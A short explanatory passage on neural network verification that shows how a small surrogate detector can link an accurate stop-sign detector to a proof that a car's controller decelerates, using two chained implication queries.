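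A small detector could also serve as a stepping stone to a proof about an accurate one. Let g be the accurate detector and h a small one trained to output "yes" whenever g does. The verifier would then prove two statements:

1. If g(x) = "yes", then h(x) = "yes".
2. If h(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Together, the two statements prove the stop-sign property for g, although f and g never appear in the same query. The small detector h describes the set of images that nobody could write down as a formula, and it can accept some images without signs as long as the car brakes for them too. Each statement still needs a stacked query over the whole space of images, so this approach would help only if h is much smaller than f and g.
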